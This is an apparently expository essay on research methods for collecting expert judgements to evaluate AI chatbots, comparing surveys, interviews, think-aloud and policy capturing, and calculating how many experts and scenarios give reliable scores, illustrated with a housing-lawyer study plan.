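In the meetings, experts often said how they would change their ratings now that they understood the task better. None of them went back and changed their survey answers, so the recorded ratings show what they thought before the discussion. Baret and colleagues think the experts may have felt they had already corrected themselves by speaking up. The survey was also long, which may have discouraged them. In later rounds, the organisers dropped the option to revise ratings.

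In 2021, the experts' ratings on the numeracy questions suggested that they disagreed about what AI could do, but their written reasons and discussion showed that they broadly agreed. Some had rated whether a system could answer those particular questions, while others had rated a general ability that the questions were supposed to represent. Some also knew of recent results that colleagues in other specialties had missed. A researcher with only the ratings would have mistaken much of the difference in ratings for a dispute about AI.

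The agreement in the meeting could also have been partly politeness, since experts may go along with the majority when colleagues are listening. The Delphi method keeps ratings anonymous to prevent this. A second set of private ratings would have shown how many experts had really changed their minds. The organisers might have collected them by asking the experts to rate the most disputed questions again in the last twenty minutes of the meeting.

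For the later rounds, the organisers wrote longer instructions with sample questions. The experts understood the task better, but their ratings still varied widely. Agreement on the literacy questions rose between 2016 and the later rounds, but agreement on the numeracy questions did not. Kappa was generally low. Baret and colleagues conclude that they could not reach consensus from the ratings alone, but usually could once they also considered the discussions.

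### The survey without a meeting

In 2022, the project also tried a survey without a meeting. It used science questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, and the core group of experts was rating the same questions. The organisers contacted 170 experienced computer scientists, of whom 44 replied and 18 completed the survey. Another 15 responses came from graduate students, for a total of 33.

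This was not a controlled test of whether a meeting adds anything to a survey, because the organisers did not assign experts to the two groups at random. Nearly half of the new group were students, while the core group had worked with the project before. Nobody in the core group revised any ratings after the meeting, so comparing the two groups' ratings can't show an effect of the meeting, only whether a different and larger panel would have given different answers. Baret and colleagues report that a small group gives similar overall results to a large one.

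The organisers randomly divided the 44 experts who had replied into four groups of 11. They offered one group €800, one co-authorship of a report, one both and one neither. More than half of those offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. Experts offered both were the most likely to finish. However, when asked why they had taken part, respondents most often cited interest in the test questions. They may well have been interested, but the experiment suggests that many wouldn't have finished without the money. With only 11 people in each group, the exact effect is uncertain.

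Baret and colleagues doubt that the OECD could repeat such a large survey every few years. The experts also kept citing benchmark results to justify their ratings, so the project began collecting those results directly.

### Thinking aloud while filling in a form

Researchers can combine the two methods by having people think aloud as they fill in a survey. Unlike a cognitive interview, which tests a draft form, this method produces ratings the researchers intend to use. *Think-Aloud Surveys* (Nielsen, Salminen and colleagues, 2021) reports a user study of the method in which the transcripts helped explain why people chose particular points on rating scales. Participants also reported usability problems and suggested improvements.

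Nielsen and colleagues see an advantage in thinking aloud because it prompted people to explain their choices. It could also be a drawback, since explaining a choice may change it. A researcher who wants to compare the ratings with those from an ordinary survey needs another group that fills in the same form silently.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the risk. Participants judged from photographs whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI, which was wrong a quarter of the time, recommended an answer and explained it either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

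In an online experiment, 65 people used two kinds of explanation, lists of ingredients and similar meals, and then compared them in a questionnaire. The lists were preferred by 63 per cent. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 48 per cent of the time with the lists and 63 per cent of the time with the similar meals. Designers who relied only on a survey of preferences would have chosen the explanation that was worse at helping people catch the AI's mistakes.

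Eleven other people did the same task in person while thinking aloud and then gave a short interview. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, the opposite of the online result. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. They cite a third group, who had to predict the AI's decisions and so could hardly ignore the explanations. Most of that group also preferred the similar meals.

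However, the comparison was not controlled. The people who thought aloud were mostly graduate students in their twenties and had an interviewer present, while the others were online workers without one. Fox, Ericsson and Best's analysis doesn't settle the question because it covered performance, not preferences.

### The reasons doctors gave and the reasons they used

Policy capturing offers a more direct comparison of the two methods, because the researcher can infer from an expert's ratings how much weight she gave each factor, then ask her how much she thinks she gave. *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed the research on such statistical approaches to judgement. Later work, such as *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), dealt with how to measure people's insight into their own judgements.

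Evans, Harries and colleagues made such a comparison in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), with 35 family doctors from around Plymouth, England. Each doctor read descriptions of 130 imaginary patients on a computer and rated how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The descriptions contained 13 pieces of information, such as age, weight and smoking, which varied almost independently of one another. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer asked the doctor to score, from 0 to 10, how much each piece of information had influenced the ratings.

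| Information about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings showed this, by a statistical test (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

The doctors were right about cholesterol, but most of them overestimated how many other things they had considered. The table exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a statistical test can miss a small influence with only 130 ratings per doctor. But the average weights show a similar gap. The typical doctor gave family history a 7 out of 10 and cholesterol a 9, while in the ratings cholesterol had about six times the weight of family history.

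Doctors were usually right when they said that something had not influenced them, but could be right or wrong when they said that it had. Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew these risk factors were important but could not weigh so many at once.

Nevertheless, the interviews revealed doctors' reasons, which the ratings could not. Eleven doctors' ratings showed that they were less likely to treat smokers, although smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Doctors who said this was their policy gave several reasons. Some thought smoking so dangerous that treating cholesterol was a waste of money. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient quit, and some asked why they should help a patient who wouldn't help himself. All three reasons would produce the same negative weight on smoking, though a health service might respond to each differently.

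Two later findings suggest where the doctors' mistaken accounts came from. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, found that doctors' stated policies resembled the information they chose to look at more than the information that affected their decisions. The housing lawyer may similarly check every answer for the move-in report, and feel that it matters because she looks for it, but give the same score whether or not it is there. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policies from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one researchers had inferred from their ratings.

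### Evidence that people can describe their choices

The case against self-knowledge is weaker than these results suggest. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that earlier studies wrongly assumed that everyone decides by weighing all the information and adding it up. Under that assumption, someone who correctly describes using a shortcut, such as always choosing the larger home, may seem mistaken.

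Researchers asked people in the United States to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. The participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered and how they had made their choices. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, including some in which people used shortcuts. Only 40 per cent of people seemed to weigh all nine attributes.

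Correlations between stated and inferred weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes and 0.57 in the one on films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower when these people were excluded. Other people, who were paid for accuracy, studied a participant's choices and estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, so these reports pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

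Shortcuts probably don't fully explain the doctors' errors, because Harries investigated whether a simple additive model had created the pattern and rejected the idea. The kind of decision may matter more. A renter only has to know what she likes, while a doctor has also learned what ought to count. Harries found some support for the idea that doctors' stated policies reflect an ideal of how to decide. Like the doctors, the housing lawyer has learned what ought to count, so a researcher has particular reason to test her explanation if it matches the textbook.

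A researcher can probably put more trust in an expert when she says that something she noticed made no difference. This doesn't apply to influences she never noticed, such as the position of the stockings in the stocking experiment.

### What a choice between two patients leaves out

The kidney-allocation studies relate to another weakness of surveys, which is that people can make the same choice for different reasons. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) used online workers' choices between pairs of patients to work out how much priority an algorithm should give different kinds of patient. The paper warns against using its weights in a real exchange, partly because the survey had only two values for attributes such as age. With two values, a researcher can't tell whether priority falls steadily with age or drops suddenly at 70.

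Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about such choices. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count. They then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained their reasons. One pair was tailored to the participant, and the other two were the same for everyone.

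Half of the participants used cut-offs or similar rules. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, because losing a parent would cause enormous suffering whether there was one child or two. A model that adds a point for each dependent will wrongly predict that she prefers a patient with two children to a patient with one. Some participants counted dependents only if they were young. Others counted time on the waiting list only between five and ten years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

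In one of the shared pairs, three participants chose Patient A in different ways. The first saw that every fact she cared about favoured A. The second gave each patient points and added them up. The third noted that B had waited two years longer, dismissed the difference as too small, and went by years of life gained. A survey would record only that all three chose A. But if B had waited eight years longer, the third participant might have changed her vote, while the first, who ignored waiting time, would have kept hers.

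The interviews were less useful for measuring how much each fact mattered. Most participants said they gave facts different weights, but could only say which mattered more. When Keswani and colleagues described five general strategies and asked which fitted, many participants confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. The reasons they gave while choosing were more informative.

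### The same patients in a survey and an interview

The two shared pairs came from an earlier survey, so we can compare people's choices under each method. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had 82 people choose between patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with some pairs repeated. In the first shared pair, survey respondents chose Patient A 63 per cent of the time, compared with 14 of the 20 interview participants (70 per cent). In the second, the figures were 53 per cent and 12 of 20 (60 per cent).

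With only 20 interviews, a gap of seven percentage points is one or two people, so there is no sign that having to explain a choice changed it much. The comparison also isn't controlled, because different people took part, the interviewers added each patient's criminal record, and the survey specified elderly dependents while at least one interview participant pictured a child.

Four of the 20 interview participants changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant, usually while explaining themselves. One said that working hours shouldn't count, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Keswani and colleagues think such discussion may bring people closer to their considered view. The interviewer's questions could also have caused the changes, but people's choices vary even without an interviewer. In the survey, people departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time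 for controversial pairs, compared with 1 per cent or less for easy ones.

Experts' scores may also be least stable for the scenarios they disagree on, which is another reason to repeat the scoring before interviewing them about those scenarios.

### Whether to interview before or after the survey

Interviewing first makes sense if the researcher doesn't yet know what to ask. Goldfarb and colleagues used their early interviews to decide which qualities to evaluate and which prompts to test, and to find the topics on which informed professionals disagree in good faith. A survey of a hundred housing lawyers could have missed the move-in report, but three or four such interviews beforehand might have led the researcher to include it on the form.

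For *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria*, Mitts (2025) conducted interviews and then a survey at Meta. In eight one-hour interviews, people answered questions about short videos, explained how they had reached their answers, and compared them with an AI's. From the transcripts, Mitts identified six skills, then asked 1,515 survey respondents to rate their importance. For one set of videos, about three-quarters rated each of two skills, remembering and setting priorities, very or extremely important.

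The 1,515 survey respondents could rate only the six skills that came up in the eight interviews, so the survey couldn't reveal any skill the interviews had missed. Mitts chose interviewees who were good at introspection, and they may solve such puzzles in unusual ways. The importance ratings are also stated weights, so they have the weaknesses that the doctors' study revealed. The participants weren't domain experts, and Mitts presents the work as a proof of concept.

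The survey should preferably go to lawyers who were not in the first interviews, because an hour of discussing what the chatbot failed to ask may teach them to look for such omissions.

Interviews after a survey are better for explaining its results, such as why two lawyers gave the same answer a 2 and a 5. The researcher can ask about the most puzzling scores instead of guessing beforehand which scenarios will be interesting. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists in their study after the survey.

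Researchers may also need this order if they want to hide what they are studying. For *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026), participants first completed eight tasks, believing the study was about how well AI explains new topics. The researchers then revealed the real purpose and interviewed them about their answers. This kept knowledge of the purpose from influencing the survey answers, but participants knew the purpose when they explained those answers. It would be safer to ask open questions before revealing the purpose and more specific ones afterwards.

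If the budget allows, a team can interview experts both before and after the survey. A few lawyers help write the survey, others fill it in, and the researcher then interviews some of the second group about the questions they disagreed on.

### What each method costs

Interviews take far more expert time per verdict than surveys. Boerstler and colleagues' participants averaged eight or nine seconds on each repeated pair of patients, so they could judge 60 pairs in about ten minutes. Keswani and colleagues' interviews lasted around 45 minutes and covered three pairs, along with more general questions. Experts need longer to read AI outputs. In *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of LLMs for Medical Systematic Reviews* (2023), 16 specialists each discussed three AI-written texts in an hour, or about 20 minutes per text including the introductions.

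The difference in researchers' time can be even larger. In Medical Xpress' *What's an underrated way to study decisions?* (2023), Nick Byrd, who tested thinking aloud on trick questions, says that an in-person think-aloud study took three people three months, while an online survey with the same number of participants took one person three hours. Software can shorten the work, as in the Game of 24 study.

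The table gives rough estimates for a study with about a dozen experts. These estimates depend heavily on the material. GDPval's experts, for example, needed more than an hour for a single comparison.

| Method | What it yields | Expert time | Researcher time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating survey | Many verdicts that the researcher can compare | A few minutes per answer | Days, mostly to write and test the form | Experts understand a question differently and nobody notices |
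| Policy capturing | The weight of each feature in an expert's ratings | Several hours per expert | One or two weeks, mostly to write the answers | The model misses if-then rules and features that never varied |
| Think-aloud | What the expert noticed, and in what order | Somewhat longer than silent review | Weeks, or less with software | Experts leave out what they do from habit |
| Talk-through | Reasons, exceptions and facts that would change the verdict | About 20 minutes per answer | Weeks | Experts name reasons that the question suggested or that didn't affect the score |
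| Survey followed by a meeting | Causes of disagreement, including misread questions | The survey plus about three hours | Weeks | Experts follow the group, or change their minds without changing their ratings |
| Written decision procedure | A rule that others can apply | Many hours over several rounds | Months | Experts apply the rule consistently but don't believe its verdicts |

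## How many experts and how many scenarios are needed

A housing lawyer takes about 20 minutes to talk through each chatbot answer, so a researcher can't keep adding lawyers until a result looks reliable. The number of lawyers needed depends on the purpose of the study. Three will probably spot the most common faults in the chatbot's answers, but they are too few to measure precisely how often the chatbot gives good advice, even if each lawyer reviews a thousand answers.

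### Finding the considerations experts use

Suppose one housing lawyer in five would point out in an interview that a tenant who sues may get a bad reference from the landlord. The chance that any one lawyer doesn't mention it is 0.8, so the chance that three lawyers all leave it out is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. That leaves a 49 per cent chance that at least one of them brings it up. With eight lawyers, the chance is 83 per cent. In general, if a share p of experts would raise a consideration, the chance that at least one of n experts raises it is:

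1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of experts who would raise it | Chance with 3 experts | Chance with 8 | Chance with 12 | Experts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.6% | 99.98% | 5 |
| 20% | 49% | 83% | 93% | 14 |
| 10% | 27% | 57% | 72% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 46% | 59 |

An expert can hold a view and not think to mention it. If 40 per cent of lawyers worry about references but only half of those say so, the probability p that any one lawyer mentions the worry is 0.2. A question that got every worried lawyer to say so would raise the chance of hearing the worry from at least one of three lawyers from 49 to 78 per cent, about as much as interviewing four more lawyers.

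These figures are for a single consideration, and hearing every consideration takes more lawyers. If there are ten, each with a p of 0.2, eight lawyers will mention about eight of them on average, but the chance that they mention all ten is only 16 per cent (assuming that mentioning one doesn't make another more likely). A 95 per cent chance of hearing all ten takes 24 lawyers. A hundred such considerations would take only 34, while ten with a p of 0.1 would take 51. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, found the same pattern in simulations, where the sample size needed depended more on how likely each consideration was to come up than on how many there were.

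### Saturation

Researchers rarely know p in advance, so many keep interviewing until saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up no new considerations. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, tested how soon this happens, using 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria about how people discuss sex and how truthfully they report it to researchers. Two analysts coded the interviews in batches of six and noted when each code first appeared. The 30 interviews from Ghana produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73 per cent) appeared in the first six interviews and 100 (92 per cent) in the first twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews added five more codes, only one of which was new in substance.

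The 92 per cent is a share of the codes found in 30 interviews, and nobody knows how many more codes would have emerged in 300. The interviewers asked every woman the same questions in the same order, which probably made the answers overlap more than they would in a loosely structured talk-through.

*Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) reviewed 23 articles on saturation. Apart from a few outliers, the studies that analysed real interviews reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13. Most of them interviewed similar people about a narrow topic, usually to do with health. In the study closest to expert judgement, doctors explained how they managed sore throats without antibiotics. The researchers reported saturation at 14 interviews, but they had only 14, so we can't tell whether another interview would have added anything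 new.

Identifying a consideration takes fewer interviews than understanding it. In one study that Hennink and Kaiser reviewed, nine interviews covered 91 per cent of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand what the codes meant to people. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) gives similar guidelines of nine interviews for themes and 24 for meaning. Interviewing nine lawyers could therefore be enough to learn that the move-in report matters, but not when it matters or what can replace it.

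Hennink and Kaiser would object to the table above because formulas like this one require a random sample and a known p, and interview studies usually have neither. They fear that such formulas give a "misleading veil of scientific authenticity". Sim, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, also find questionable assumptions in rules of thumb and in numbers taken from earlier studies. These are good reasons not to use the formula to justify exactly 14 interviews, but it still shows how easily a handful of interviews can miss an uncommon, important view.

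A researcher can also decide when to stop as the interviews go along. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a rule by Francis and colleagues, who suggest analysing perhaps ten interviews first and stopping once three more in a row bring up nothing new. The last three interviews are a weak test on their own. If each expert has a 20 per cent chance of raising a consideration, three in a row will miss it about half the time. The rule works mainly because it requires at least 13 interviews, which together would miss that consideration only 5 or 6 per cent of the time. If each expert had only a 10 per cent chance of raising it, 13 interviews would miss it about a quarter of the time.

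The scenarios have to vary as well as the lawyers, because thirteen lawyers who all discuss the same deposit dispute may reach saturation on that dispute without ever mentioning eviction. If landlords' lawyers see things that tenants' lawyers don't, each group needs its own interviews. A view held by a fifth of landlords' lawyers and no tenants' lawyers would be held by only about a tenth of an evenly mixed sample.

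### A stable average score for each response

Some teams need a reliable score for each response, perhaps to train an automated judge. One expert's score may be too erratic for this, but the average of several experts' scores is steadier. In 1910, the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for calculating how much averaging improves reliability.

If r is the single-expert ICC, averaging n experts leaves the share r, which comes from real differences between responses, unchanged and divides the remaining 1 − r by n:

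ICC of the average = r / (r + (1 − r) / n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

An r of 0.269 is towards the upper end of the range for the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues. With this r and three experts, the formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525. The table also includes the psychiatrists' lowest r, 0.087, which was for boundaries.

| Single-expert ICC | ICC with 3 experts | Experts needed for 0.75 | Experts needed for 0.90 |
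|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.222 | 32 | 95 |
| 0.269 | 0.525 | 9 | 25 |
| 0.550 | 0.786 | 3 | 8 |

A developer needs 32 psychiatrists to read every response only if the exact score matters, and no developer is likely to pay for that many. A developer who only wants to rank the responses can ignore consistent differences in how high or low the experts score, provided every expert rates every response. The ICC for boundaries is then roughly 0.3, and the average rating from seven psychiatrists reaches 0.75. Rewriting the rubric to raise r could save even more expert time.

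### When the average is nobody's standard

A high ICC for the average means that another panel recruited in the same way would produce similar averages, but there may be no expert who would accept them. If half of all housing lawyers give the deposit answer a 2 and the other half give it a 4, the average will approach 3 as the panel grows, even though no lawyer gave that score.

The average also depends on whom the researcher recruits. With three strict lawyers for every lenient one, the panel's average would settle at 2.5 just as reliably. Jafari and colleagues note that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist task, so a few experts' standards can strongly affect the model.

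The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method is a procedure for deciding which patients should have a given treatment. It usually uses a panel of nine doctors, though 7 to 15 is acceptable. The doctors rate each case from 1 to 9 in private, meet to discuss the results, and then rate again. The panel's verdict is the median rating. But if at least three of the nine doctors choose 1 to 3 and at least three choose 7 to 9, the case counts as uncertain, whatever the median is.

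Suppose five lawyers give a letter an 8 and four give it a 2. Under the RAND/UCLA rule the letter counts as uncertain, even though its median of 8 suggests strong approval. A panel of three can't support such a rule, because a single dissenter could be careless, hold an unusual view or represent half the profession. With nine lawyers, the researcher can at least see whether the dissenters form a group. If they do, the researcher can report a separate average for each group's standard, as long as each group is large enough for a stable average.

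Nine experts give an average ICC of 0.77 when r is 0.269, but only 0.46 when r is 0.087. So the customary panel is large enough for some questions and too small for others.

### Scoring a model

A developer may care more about the chatbot's overall score, such as the share of its answers that housing lawyers would pass, than about any one answer. Random errors on individual answers partly cancel out in such a score, which may be why the OECD's small panel of computer scientists produced similar overall results to a larger one. But if the lawyers on the panel happen to be strict, they will be strict about every answer, so that error won't cancel out.

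Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, gives a way to calculate how much each source of error matters. The idea is that the researcher used one set of experts and items but wants a conclusion about all the experts and items that could have been in the study. If every expert rates every item, the error variance of the overall score is:

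V_experts / n_experts + V_items / n_items + V_residual / (n_experts × n_items)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's score and the score that an unlimited number of experts and items would give. The two scores will be within two standard errors of each other about 95 per cent of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas used this framework for HealthBench and estimated variance components (the part of the spread due to each source) of 0.0043 for physicians, 0.0286 for criteria and 0.1477 for the residual. If we treat their criteria as the items, the formula gives:

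| Experts | Items | Ratings | Part from experts | Part from items | Part from residual | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.00143 | 0.00029 | 0.00049 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.00143 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.00043 | 0.00029 | 0.00015 | 0.029 |

With three experts and 100 items, a score of 70 per cent could easily be nine points too high or too low. Using 1,000 items reduces that margin only to about eight points, because the error from differences between experts doesn't change. Even with unlimited items, three experts leave a standard error of 3.8 points. Ten experts rating 100 items give a more precise score than three experts rating 1,000, with a third of the ratings, although physicians differed very little in their general strictness.

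This is an illustration, not a forecast for HealthBench, because the 0.0286 is the variance between 34 rubric criteria, and the differences between scenarios are part of the residual. The earlier estimate attributed about 20 per cent of the total variance to differences between responses that both physicians saw. Moving that share from the residual to the items changes the three standard errors to 0.050, 0.039 and 0.034, and ten experts with 100 items still give the smallest error.

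Three physicians would give a less precise estimate if the study used a single criterion, because a physician's strictness on particular criteria averages out only across many criteria. With one criterion, the standard error would be about 0.08, however many scenarios the three physicians read.

Comparing two chatbots needs fewer experts than scoring one, because a lawyer's strictness largely cancels out if she judges both chatbots' answers to the same questions. But she may consistently prefer one chatbot's style, and more scenarios won't reduce that error, so even a comparison needs several lawyers.

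### Dividing a fixed budget

In all these calculations, every expert rates every item, but that is often a poor use of expert time. Suppose a team can afford 300 ratings. With the same HealthBench components, it could divide them in several ways:

| Experts | Items | Ratings per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 300 | 1 | 0.032 |
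| 30 | 300 | 1 | 0.027 |

The best design has many experts who each rate a different set of ten items. For an overall score, adding experts is clearly worth paying for, but adding ratings of each item may not be. However, recruiting 30 lawyers for ten ratings each takes a lot of work, and researchers can't measure agreement if no two lawyers see the same answer.

Research seems to conflict on whether to spend a rating budget on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends more items, because studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting more ratings on fewer items, as many as 100 per item, can make results more reproducible.

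Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that whether it is better to add raters or items depends on what the researcher measures. They built a simulator from five sets of real ratings. In one set, 123 people had rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Each run simulated human ratings and the outputs of two models. Model A's outputs followed the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's contained added noise. The researchers then checked how many ratings it took to establish that A was better, testing totals from 100 to 50,000.

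One measure was accuracy, the share of items on which a model matches the majority of raters. For the safety conversations, at one of the higher noise levels, this measure required 1,000 ratings, and one rating per conversation worked best. Another measure compared the full spread of raters' opinions on each conversation with the model's. It required only 500 ratings, and 80 per conversation worked best. It makes sense that this measure benefits from more ratings per conversation, because a single rating can't show how opinion is divided.

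In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a less technical account, Korn and Welty (2026) warn that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. This advice suits studies that measure the range of opinion. For studies that need only a majority verdict, they recommend adding items instead.

The simulation also makes small sets of items look better than they are. With 500 ratings and 80 per conversation, the team would use about six conversations. That can be enough in a simulation where model B is uniformly slightly worse. But a real chatbot may handle deposits well and evictions badly, and six questions about deposits would not reveal this. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and did not test their results on newly collected data. Their raters judged material such as offensive comments and tweets about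 jobs, not professional advice.

The team's simulator drew new raters for every item, although in practice the same people rate many items. In a second study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), the team therefore resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave each one. They looked at p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

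For the safety conversations, with 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when raters' identities were ignored and 0.045 when they were taken into account. When the two models were made more alike, 25,000 ratings were enough if identities were ignored, but even 50,000 were too few if they were included. In another dataset, the same people rated all 20 social media comments in a batch. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 when accuracy was the measure.

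A researcher who treats 1,000 ratings from three lawyers as 1,000 independent opinions will miscalculate the error. Pandita and colleagues had few datasets to choose from, because most published ones don't record which rater gave which rating. An anonymous code for each expert is easy to keep and lets others calculate the error properly.

### Estimating agreement

If the aim is to measure how far experts agree, the number of scenarios matters less than how many of them fall into the rarer category. Earlier, two lawyers agreed on 90 of 100 answers in two different ways. A standard large-sample formula gives these intervals for kappa:

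| Answers | Both pass | They disagree | Both fail | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half good, half bad | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.68–0.92 |
| Mostly good | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.16–0.73 |

The second interval runs from almost no agreement to fairly good agreement, because kappa depends heavily on the five answers that both lawyers failed. With the same number of disagreements, kappa would be 0.23 if both had failed two answers and 0.56 if both had failed eight. Narrowing the second interval to the width of the first would take about 600 answers.

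Rarity may also be why Goldfarb and colleagues' interval for state control was more than twice as wide as the one for source type, although each set had about 150 items.

The researcher can save the lawyers' time by including more answers that they are likely to mark as failures. If only 5 per cent of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, the researcher would need about 600 randomly chosen answers to get 30 dangerous ones. Reviewing 30 suspicious answers and 30 ordinary ones takes a tenth of the time. The resulting kappa describes agreement on that mixture, so the researcher should report how he chose the answers. He also needs a separate random sample to estimate how often the chatbot fails.

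With more experts, the estimate depends less on any one of them. An unusual lawyer in a group of three is in two of the three possible pairs, but in a group of eight, that lawyer is in only seven of the 28.

### A plan for one study

Suppose a legal aid charity wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers to tenants its housing lawyers would pass, and why they fail the rest. It could plan the study like this:

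| Stage | Lawyers | Material | Total expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | At least 13 | One shared answer and two others for each lawyer | At least 13 hours |
| Testing the form | 6, in two rounds of three | A draft form and a few answers | 6 hours |
| Rating | 12 new lawyers | 40 shared answers, 25 others for each lawyer, 10 repeats | 60 hours |
| Follow-up interviews | 6 of the 12 raters | The most disputed shared answers | 6 hours |

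The charity begins with ten interviews and continues until three in a row bring up nothing new. About half of the lawyers represent tenants and the rest represent landlords. With 13 lawyers, the interviews cover 27 answers, which should include deposits, evictions, repairs and rent increases. The one answer that all the lawyers review shows how differently they react to the same text.

The researcher turns the considerations from the interviews into a form, with the overall pass or fail first, then specific faults. He tests the form in cognitive interviews with three lawyers, rewrites the unclear questions and tries it on three more.

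Twelve lawyers who took no part in the earlier stages then rate the answers. Each lawyer makes 75 ratings, which takes five hours at four minutes per answer, preferably spread over several days. All 12 rate the same 40 answers, about half of which the researcher chose because they seem likely to fail. The 12 lawyers form 66 pairs for measuring agreement on these shared answers. If the single-expert ICC is 0.269, the average of the 12 verdicts on each shared answer will have an ICC of 0.82.

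Each lawyer also rates 25 answers that no other lawyer sees, which the researcher draws at random from the chatbot's answers to real tenants. Only these answers, 300 in all, count towards the chatbot's score, because the shared ones are deliberately harder. With the HealthBench components, the standard error would be about 0.031, so a score of 70 per cent would mean somewhere between 64 and 76 per cent. A few weeks later, each lawyer rates ten of her own 25 answers again to show how consistent she is.

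Housing lawyers may differ in strictness far more than the HealthBench physicians did, so the researcher should estimate the variance components after all 12 lawyers have rated the first 20 shared answers. If differences between the lawyers account for a large part of the variance, the charity should recruit more lawyers and give each fewer answers. If the residual is large, the charity should add answers.

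In the last stage, the researcher interviews six of the raters, three who passed most of the disputed answers and three who failed most of them. Each first rates two or three of those answers again, in case her verdict has changed.

The plan needs 31 lawyers and about 85 hours of their time, which may be too much for a charity. Using six raters instead of 12, each rating 50 answers of her own, would cut the rating stage from 60 hours to 40. The standard error would rise only from 0.031 to 0.036 if the HealthBench components apply. But the six lawyers would form only 15 pairs, and if two of them had a stricter standard than the rest, the charity couldn't tell whether a third of the profession shared that standard or only those two did.
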